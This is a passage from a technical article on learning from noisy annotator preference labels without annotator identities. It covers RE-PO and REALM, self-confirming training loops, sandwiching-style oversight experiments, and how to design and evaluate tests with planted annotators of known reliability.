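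The paper tested the method on 10,461 pairs from MultiPref, with the real codes of 227 annotators, against a baseline that gave every annotator an equal vote. The main benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, has a language model judge each chatbot's answers against a reference chatbot's. Its length-controlled win rate adjusts for the judge's preference for long answers. With DPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the method raised this rate from 35.6% to 38.3%. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, the win rate rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. For a Qwen model, the AlpacaEval 2 rate rose by about one point and the Arena-Hard rate fell by about one.

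Most of the Llama gain came from re-estimating the labels. The length-controlled win rate was 37.5% with the re-estimated labels alone and 35.8% with the weights alone. Re-estimation also raised the share of pairs dropped as ties from 12% to 29%. This left 19% fewer pairs to train on, and training time per epoch fell by the same percentage.

It is hard to tell how much of the gain came from knowing who was reliable and how much from dropping contested pairs. The paper compared its method with removing labels that annotators had marked as guesses or low-confidence, which gave 36.1% but removed only 4% of the labels. Dropping as many pairs as the method did, starting with those where the vote was closest, would have been a better comparison.

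### Annotation position as a stand-in for identity

HelpSteer2 has no annotator codes, so the same paper used the position of each rating in a list as a substitute. It treated every rating in the first position as the work of one annotator, and so on, for six stand-ins in total. The paper doesn't claim that these recover real people. It argues instead that they capture systematic differences in annotation quality, and gives three pieces of evidence:

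- Estimated reliability varied from 0.48 to 0.70 across positions.
- The first three positions had higher and less variable scores, while the fourth and fifth had larger gaps between the two answers and the sixth had the smallest.
- Training with the method improved results on HelpSteer2.

The differences between positions could also come from how NVIDIA collected the data. According to Wang and colleagues, about 1,000 people supplied the ratings, so each position probably mixes the work of many annotators. Three people rated each answer at first, and NVIDIA recruited two more only when those three disagreed strongly about its helpfulness. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) also gives three to five annotations per sample for HelpSteer2-Preference, a later version. If the lists preserve the order of collection, the fourth and later positions exist only for contested answers, so ratings there would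 look different and agree less with the others even if every annotator were equally good. This would explain why the break falls between the third and fourth positions, but not why there is a sixth position.

The gains in training are weak evidence too, because the method dropped 32% of the HelpSteer2 pairs as ties, compared with 12% for the equal vote. Some of the improvement also only reversed a loss caused by training. The untrained Llama model had a raw win rate of 31.6%, which DPO on HelpSteer2 lowered to 29.0%, and the new method raised it only to 29.4%. The length-controlled win rate did rise above the untrained model's, from 30.3% to 31.8%.

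The evidence therefore doesn't justify treating a rating's position as a substitute for the annotator's identity. Two simple tests would tell us more. One is to look only at answers with exactly three ratings and check whether the positions still differ. The other is to shuffle the ratings within each list and train again. If the gains survived the shuffle, position could not have caused them. An engineer with a similar column should first ask the company how it filled the positions, because if the platform always puts the same person in the same position, the positions do identify annotators.

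### RE-PO and labels without names

*RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) infers during training whether each label is correct. Its method, robust enhanced policy optimization, can use annotator codes but doesn't need them. Without codes, it treats the whole file as the work of one annotator and learns a single average reliability, so any differences it finds between labels come from the model's own predictions.

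Suppose a label in the pooled file says B is better, the model gives A a probability of 0.9, and annotators are right 70% of the time on average. If the label is right, the model's probability for the true answer is 0.1 and the annotator's probability of choosing it is 0.7. If the label is wrong, the corresponding numbers are 0.9 and 0.3. The probability that the label is right is

$$w = \frac{0.1 \times 0.7}{0.1 \times 0.7 + 0.9 \times 0.3} = \frac{0.07}{0.34} \approx 0.21$$

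With codes, the same label would get 0.68 if it came from an expert and 0.14 if it came from a non-expert.

RE-PO repeats this calculation throughout training. It starts with a guess of each annotator's reliability, usually 0.9. For every batch of pairs, it calculates $w$ from the model's current predictions and trains on the corrected labels with the loss given earlier. It then moves each annotator's reliability a tenth of the way towards the average $w$ of that annotator's labels in the batch. When there are two possible answers and $\beta = 2p - 1$, training on a freshly calculated $w$ changes the model in exactly the same direction as training on REALM's mixture. The two methods differ mainly in how they update the reliabilities.

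Cao and colleagues fine-tuned two chatbots, with seven and eight billion parameters, on pairs without annotator codes. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. Label smoothing treats every label as slightly uncertain. rDPO adjusts the loss for an error rate that the engineer must supply, and Hölder-DPO uses a loss that extreme outliers barely affect.

| Training | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
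|---|---|---|
| None | 21.1% | 29.7% |
| DPO | 28.5% | 40.8% |
| DPO with label smoothing | 29.7% | 41.3% |
| rDPO | 28.1% | 37.3% |
| Hölder-DPO | 30.1% | 39.3% |
| DPO with RE-PO | 35.5% | 44.1% |

RE-PO also improved three other training losses on both models, though label smoothing beat it in two of the six cases. Mistral's seven-point gain came from starting the reliability at 0.9, and starting it at 0.55, 0.75 or 0.99 reduced the gain to two or three points. The chosen settings were those that did best on this benchmark, so the seven-point gain is probably somewhat overstated.

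On MultiPref, where RE-PO learned a separate reliability for each of the 227 annotators, it beat DPO by 3.0 points with Mistral and 4.4 with Llama. These comparisons don't show how much the separate reliabilities helped, because the baseline was plain DPO rather than RE-PO with one shared reliability. The learned reliabilities also shouldn't be taken literally, because they depend on the starting guess. Most were close to 1, and the peak of their distribution moved closer to 1 when the starting guess was higher. The error-table method gave the same annotators an average of 0.65, though the two scales aren't strictly comparable because the error tables include ties.

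The individual probabilities can still be useful for finding bad labels. One prompt asked for a single number classifying a text about a film. Both answers gave the right number, but the chosen one continued with a long series of invented exercises, while the rejected one added a short explanation. RE-PO estimated a probability of about 0.04 that this label was right.

### How training can confirm the model's mistakes

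In ordinary training, a label has the most influence when the model confidently disagrees with it. RE-PO and REALM reverse this. If the model gives B a probability of 0.1, a pooled label for B changes the score gap about a ninth as much as it would in ordinary training. At a probability of 0.01, it changes the gap about a 75th as much. This protects the model from wrong labels when it is right, but if it is wrong, the labels that could correct it are the first to lose influence, and they lose more as the model becomes more confident.

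A freshly calculated $w$ can reverse the direction of training only if the estimated reliability is below 0.5, although Cao and colleagues describe a low $w$ as reversing it. An expert may get such an estimate if the model is wrong about most of the questions they labelled. In the example, where the reliability is above 0.5, the model gives B a probability of 0.1 and the corrected target is 0.21, so the label still pulls slightly towards B.

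If the errors are scattered and there are many labels on related facts, these weak effects can add up and eventually correct the model, though real training may stop long before then. When the errors follow a pattern, more training may not help at all, as the file with the length habit shows.

Suppose the engineer restores the annotator codes and begins with ordinary training, which produces a reward model that always prefers the longer answer. The first update then assigns the non-experts a reliability of 0.9 and the experts 0.5, because they agree with the model at those rates. A label with a reliability of 0.5 has no influence, so the next round of training uses only the non-experts' labels, and the preference for long answers gets stronger.

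The loss itself favours length, so the problem is not only an unlucky start. If the reward model had to follow either truth or length, and each annotator had their own reliability, the average loss would be 0.53 for truth and 0.44 for length. Length gives the lower loss because the seven annotators who share that habit are easier to predict than the three who know the answers. A model with strong knowledge of the truth may still avoid learning the habit, as REALM's did on PIQA.

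Ghiasvand and colleagues found that REALM did not memorize the unreliable annotators' labels even when trained ten times as long, because those labels had lost their influence early in training. If the model wrongly rated an expert as unreliable early, that expert's labels would lose influence in the same way.

Cao and colleagues prove that RE-PO's repeated updates converge to each annotator's true reliability. But the proof assumes a fixed model whose probabilities already match the true preferences, so it doesn't cover a model that is still learning from the same labels. They acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could lead the method to trust wrong labels, though they saw no sign of this in their experiments. In their controlled test, the estimates closely followed the true reliabilities, but the errors they added were random.

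Repeated updating can also fail in the opposite direction. Suppose a reward model is large enough to memorize individual pairs and fits the target of 0.21 exactly. The next update starts from 0.21 instead of 0.1 and gives 0.38, and the two after that give 0.59 and 0.77. The model ends up accepting the label without any new evidence, because each round counts the same label again.

### Safeguards

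The most useful protection is to fix the truth estimate before training. The engineer calibrates an estimate from an untouched copy of the model, scores the annotators against it, and calculates every $w$ once. The pooled label for B then stays at 0.21 however many times the reward model trains on it, which prevents both the self-confirming loop and the repeated counting. A fixed, calibrated estimate also comes closer to meeting the conditions of Cao and colleagues' proof. However, it keeps any errors that the untouched copy shares with the annotators, and it can't benefit from what the reward model learns during training, for instance when experts' labels on one treaty help the model judge a related one. To gain that benefit, the engineer can recalculate $w$ once or twice and keep the new values only if accuracy on the trusted set improves.

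Limits on the probabilities keep one confident source from overriding the others. If the engineer caps the model's estimate at 0.9, its odds never exceed 9 to 1, so an expert with a reliability of 0.95, or odds of 19 to 1, can always outweigh it. Without the cap, an estimate of 0.99 would reduce the probability of the expert's contrary label to 0.16. The engineer can also keep every estimated reliability at 0.5 or above unless checked answers show that an annotator is usually wrong, so that the model's disagreement alone never reverses anyone's labels. However, the cap also prevents the model from correcting some wrong labels, including experts' mistakes.

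The trusted set can show whether the method is suppressing good labels. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here, because the model and the annotators agree on most pairs. The engineer should draw about 50 pairs from those whose labels have lost the most influence and check the answers independently. If their average $w$ is 0.21, about ten of the labels should be right, give or take three. If 25 are right, the model's judgments are wrongly reducing the influence of correct labels, and the engineer should lower the cap or go back to simple weights. The engineer can use separate checked pairs to choose step sizes and starting reliabilities, to which REALM and RE-PO proved sensitive.

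## Testing whether the reliable annotators were found

An engineer who applies these methods to a real file gets a ranking of annotators but has no answer key to check it against. A research team can create a test with an answer key by taking questions with known answers, generating labels from annotators whose reliability it has chosen, and hiding the answers and the annotators' names. The team then runs the method and checks whether the reliable annotators ranked highest.

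### Sandwiching

The nearest existing template is sandwiching, an experiment on how well people can supervise a model that knows more than they do. Ajeya Cotra proposed it in 2021, and Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried a simplified version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. The model is more capable than the non-experts but less capable than the experts, hence the name. The non-experts try to get reliable answers from the model without help from the experts, who judge the result only at the end. If the attempt falls short, the researchers revise the method and start again. They want a method that would work the first time, with no experts to correct it.

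Bowman and colleagues replaced the experts with questions that had known answers. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects, participants scored 57% alone and the model scored 66% at best. Participants who could question the model in a chat scored 75%, but they were overconfident. When their combined votes reached the maximum confidence of 99%, the answers were right only 81% of the time.

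The researchers left two of their ten participants out of the results. One had scored 84% on MMLU without the model, and the other had scored 89% on a timed reading test where the rest averaged 49%. Without the correct answers, the researchers could not have identified these two hidden experts.

Strict sandwiching forbids any expert input, but the engineer's file includes experts' labels, though nobody knows which ones they are. The test should still keep the correct answers hidden until the final scoring, a rule that is easy to break. Bowman and colleagues showed participants the correct answer after each question, which they acknowledge departs from the protocol. Canavan and colleagues chose which layer to probe by how well contrast-consistent search performed there on GSM8K, which also requires known answers. The safest arrangement is for one person to keep the answers while others fix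 every setting before submitting their results once.

### Setting up the experiment

The team needs about 12,000 questions with two answers each, 10,000 for training and 2,000 for testing. Ten planted annotators each label a different 1,000 training questions, and in a second batch all ten label the same 1,000. The model should answer about 80% of the questions correctly, so that the annotators have something to add. A strong current model can probably answer most of MMLU correctly, so the team may need harder questions or a smaller model.

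The team then makes three copies of the same labels. The first gives each annotator a random code. The second omits the codes but keeps the rows in the order the annotators worked, and the third also shuffles the rows. Since the labels are identical, any difference in results comes from the missing identities.

The annotators should differ in the kinds of mistakes they make:

| Type | How the team generates the labels |
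|---|---|
| Random error | Correct with a fixed probability on every question |
| Common misconception | Wrong wherever a popular wrong answer exists |
| The model's own errors | Wrong on a chosen share of the questions the model gets wrong |
| Expertise in one subject | Right 95% of the time in one subject and 55% elsewhere |
| Deliberate deception | Right on easy questions, wrong on hard ones |
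| Reliable minority | A few good annotators among many who share the same wrong answers |

**Random error.** Li and colleagues simulated five annotators with error rates of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. *CrowdTeacher* (2021) draws each annotator's reliability from a Beta distribution, which ranges from 0 to 1 and has an average and spread the team can set. Random errors are an easy test. An annotator with reliability 0.9 agrees with the model on 74% of questions and one with reliability 0.55 on 53%, so a method that can't rank them from 1,000 labels each probably has a bug.

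TruthfulQA contains questions that people often answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. The datasets used to train Mallen and colleagues' quirky models include a plausible but wrong rule for each task. For example, in the task of judging whether one sentence contradicts another, the rule is to check only for words such as "not" and "never".

When a question has only two possible answers, an annotator designed to make patterned errors can end up giving correct answers. Ghiasvand and colleagues tested errors in which each annotator's answer is always a fixed number of places from the correct one in the list of options. With two options, their published formula makes at least one of the three annotators give the correct answer. That probably explains why ordinary training of their largest model reached 76% on PIQA with these supposedly harder errors, compared with 26% with random ones.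 The team should therefore measure each planted annotator's accuracy after generating the labels. Pairs have only one wrong answer, so the pattern has to be in which questions the annotator gets wrong.

**The model's own errors.** Annotators who share the model's errors test the method's weakest assumption, and the team can vary the overlap gradually. An annotator with reliability 0.55 and independent errors is wrong on 45% of the questions the model gets wrong. If the team raises that share to 80% while keeping the annotator's reliability at 0.55, agreement with the model rises from 53% to 67%. At 100% it reaches 75%, which is higher than the expert's 74%. Testing several shares between 45% and 100% shows how much overlap it takes for the method to rank a poor annotator above a good one.

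**Expertise in one subject.** Annotators who are experts in one subject are easy to simulate with MMLU, because its questions are grouped by subject. The method from Li and colleagues doesn't transfer directly, because their narrow expert gives the correct label 65% of the time outside the specialty and otherwise picks a label at random, which with two options makes the annotator right 82.5% of the time on unfamiliar subjects. Ghiasvand and colleagues used a harder arrangement with three datasets, in which each annotator was good at one, middling at another and poor at the third, so none should be dropped altogether.

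The deceiver in Li and colleagues' simulations gives a wrong label 80% of the time, which makes them easy to detect. A more careful deceiver would be right on the 70% of questions where the model is most confident and wrong on the rest. This person would look like the best annotator in the pool if annotators were scored only on the confident questions.

**A reliable minority.** Ghiasvand and colleagues also ran their simulation of one annotator with reliability 0.9 and two with reliability 0.1 with all three labelling every question. OpenBookQA has four options per question, so guessing would score 25%. On this dataset, a model trained on majority-vote labels scored 43%, one trained on Dawid-Skene labels scored 19%, and REALM scored 57%. Dawid-Skene had converged on the unreliable pair's answers.

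### Real labels with hidden identities

People's mistakes are messier than simulated ones, so the team should also use real labels and delete the codes itself. Several public datasets have annotator codes and reference answers:

| Dataset | Task | Annotators | Agreement with the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | Does one text follow from another? | 164 | – |
| SentPolarity | Is a film review positive? | 203 | 20% to 98% |
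| WikiAttack | Is a comment a personal attack? | 4,048 | 9% to 100% |
| GoEmotions | Which emotion does a comment express? | 82 | Similar for all |

RTE, with 800 pairs of texts, is the closest to a factual task. Whether a comment is an attack is partly a matter of opinion. GoEmotions is a useful control because its raters were trained, so a method that finds large differences between them is probably wrong.

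A team could control the reliability of real annotators by limiting their reading time, as Bowman and colleagues did in the timed reading test. The test uses questions from QuALITY about stories of about 5,000 words each. Participants had five minutes per question, too little to read the story, and got 49% right. Published accuracy without the limit is about 94%. Giving some annotators five minutes and others unlimited time would therefore produce human errors at roughly known rates.

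### What the method has to beat

Suppose three planted annotators are right 90% of the time and seven are right 55% of the time. The average accuracy of all ten is (3 × 0.9 + 7 × 0.55) / 10 = 0.655. Keeping only the three reliable annotators raises label accuracy to 90% but discards 70% of the labels. A model that is right 80% of the time without any annotators is more accurate than the full pool.

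The table compares these options on the 10,000 training questions, assuming that the model's errors are independent of the annotators'.

| Labels used | Questions covered | Correct | Correct where the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten annotators | 10,000 | 65.5% | 65.5% |
| Random subset | 3,000 | 65.5% | 65.5% |
| Model's own estimates | 10,000 | 80% | 0% |
| Only labels that match the model's choice | 5,930 | 88% | 0% |
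| Three best annotators | 3,000 | 90% | 90% |
| Three best, and the model elsewhere | 10,000 | 83% | 27% |

The labels that match the model's choice all repeat what it already predicted. They are still almost as accurate as the experts' labels and nearly twice as numerous, so a team that kept only these labels and compared this method only with the full pool or a random subset would report a large gain.

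The decisive comparison is therefore with the model's own estimates. An engineer can get those without paying any annotators, so finding the experts is worthwhile only if their labels improve on the estimates. Human input doesn't always improve on a good model. In the two studies reported in *Confirmation bias* (2025), people with structured assistance did no better overall than people who simply consulted an already accurate model.

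Improving on the model's accuracy is also hard. Even if we knew exactly who the experts were, using their labels for their 3,000 questions and the model's estimates for the rest would raise accuracy only from 80% to 83%, because most of the questions went to people who know less than the model. The gain would be larger if the experts had labelled more questions, or had labelled the ones the model is unsure about.

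The random subset shows whether a change came from the selection or just from training on fewer labels, and the selection made with full knowledge shows how much improvement was possible. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) similarly judges oversight methods by the gap between the results of non-expert and expert supervision. The team can report how much of the gap between the model alone and full knowledge its method closed, as Burns and colleagues did for weak supervisors.

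Dawid-Skene can use only the second batch. A majority vote on that batch would be right about 85% of the time, and a vote with the correct weights 97%. With codes and that much overlap, Dawid-Skene may work without the model, and a method that uses the model should have to beat Dawid-Skene.

As another easy control, the team shuffles the annotator codes among the labels and reruns the whole method. If the new reward model is just as accurate as the original, the annotator scores did not contribute to the original's accuracy.

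### Measuring success

**Ranking of annotators.** With three experts and seven non-experts, the simplest measure is how many experts the method ranks in its top three. A random ranking has a 1 in 120 chance of getting all three, so the team should repeat the experiment with at least 20 different pools. Rank correlation suits pools in which every annotator has a different reliability, but it can mislead when there are only two levels of skill, because even a perfect ranking of these ten people has a Spearman correlation of 0.80.

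Pooled labels are scored differently, by the share of selected labels that came from experts. That share is 30% in a random subset and 37% among labels that match the model's choice. Selecting only the correct labels would raise it to 41%, because non-experts also give many correct labels. A method that reaches 40% on the pooled copy is therefore about as good as possible.

**Label accuracy.** The team compares the selected or corrected labels with the answer key and reports how many labels remain. This comparison reveals whether a method damages good labels, but it isn't enough because a method that copies the model can score well without identifying the reliable annotators.

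**Accuracy on unseen questions.** The trained reward model judges the 2,000 test questions. At 80% accuracy, the standard error is about 0.9 points, which is large compared with the roughly three points the method could gain at most. The team should also test reworded versions of training questions to see whether the reward model learned anything from the experts. An expert's label on an obscure treaty can teach it about that treaty but not about unrelated facts, so new questions mainly show whether training helped it use what it already knew.

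One measure is accuracy on the roughly 400 test questions where the untouched model prefers the wrong answer. Any further training will reverse some of the model's close calls, and on these questions every reversal is an improvement. The right baseline is therefore a reward model trained on the model's own estimates, which will correct a few too. The team should also count the questions that went from right to wrong.

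### Signs of failure

| What the team sees | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Labels get more accurate, but the reward model stays wrong where the model was wrong | The method copies the model |
| The ranking is right with random errors and wrong with the model's own errors | Shared errors raise poor annotators' scores |
| The ranking is right on easy questions and wrong on hard ones | Skill doesn't carry over, or an annotator is deceptive |
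| The selection beats a random subset but loses to the full pool | The method discarded too many useful labels |
| Most annotators get a reliability below 0.5 | The method has swapped truth and error |
| Results vary widely between pools | There are too few labels, or the settings are fragile |

The team can find the faulty step by replacing each step's output with correct information, one step at a time. It first gives the method the true answers instead of the model's estimates. If the ranking is then right, the estimates were at fault. If the ranking is right but the reward model is still poor, the problem is in how training uses the scores.

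### How many answers to check

An engineer with a real dataset can check some of its answers independently, but can't plant annotators in it. *Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment with EffiARA* (2025) notes that projects often compare annotators' labels with known answers to filter out bad annotators. This comparison requires each label to be linked to the annotator who gave it.

Suppose an annotator's reliability is either 0.9 or 0.7. Each correct label favours 0.9 by a factor of 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3, and each wrong label favours 0.7 by a factor of 0.3/0.1, or 3. The evidence for the two values balances when about 81% of the labels are correct, so 81% is the natural pass mark.

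| Checked labels | Correct labels needed to pass | Annotator at 0.9 fails | Annotator at 0.7 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 26% | 15% |
| 20 | 17 | 13% | 11% |
| 41 | 34 | 5% | 5% |
| 80 | 66 | 1% | 1% |

About 40 checked labels are enough to judge one annotator with a 5% risk of error either way. But with three annotators at 0.9 and seven at 0.7, the chance of misjudging at least one of the ten would be 38%. Checking 80 labels per annotator reduces that to about 9%. In the engineer's original file, this requires checking 800 different questions. If all ten people had labelled the same questions, checking 80 would be enough for all of them.

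Agreement with the model is easier to collect than checked labels, but it is weaker evidence. If the model is right 80% of the time, annotators who are right 90% and 70% of the time agree with it on 74% and 62% of questions. It takes about 160 unchecked labels to distinguish the two annotators as well as 41 checked labels would, provided the errors are independent.

Checks are most informative on questions where the annotator and the model disagree. An annotator with 0.9 accuracy is right in 69% of those disagreements and one with 0.7 accuracy in 37%, so about 25 of these checks distinguish the two as well as 41 random ones. These checks also expose shared errors, because the annotator with 0.55 accuracy who repeats all of the model's mistakes is never right when disagreeing with it.

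The engineer can run the decisive comparison in the same way, even on pooled labels. They train one reward model with the chosen method and another on the model's own estimates. Both then judge a large set of new questions, including hard ones, and the engineer only needs to check the questions where the two prefer different answers. If there are 100 of these, the first reward model should be right on at least 60 before the engineer concludes that the annotators' labels helped, because two equally good models would often split them 55 to 45.
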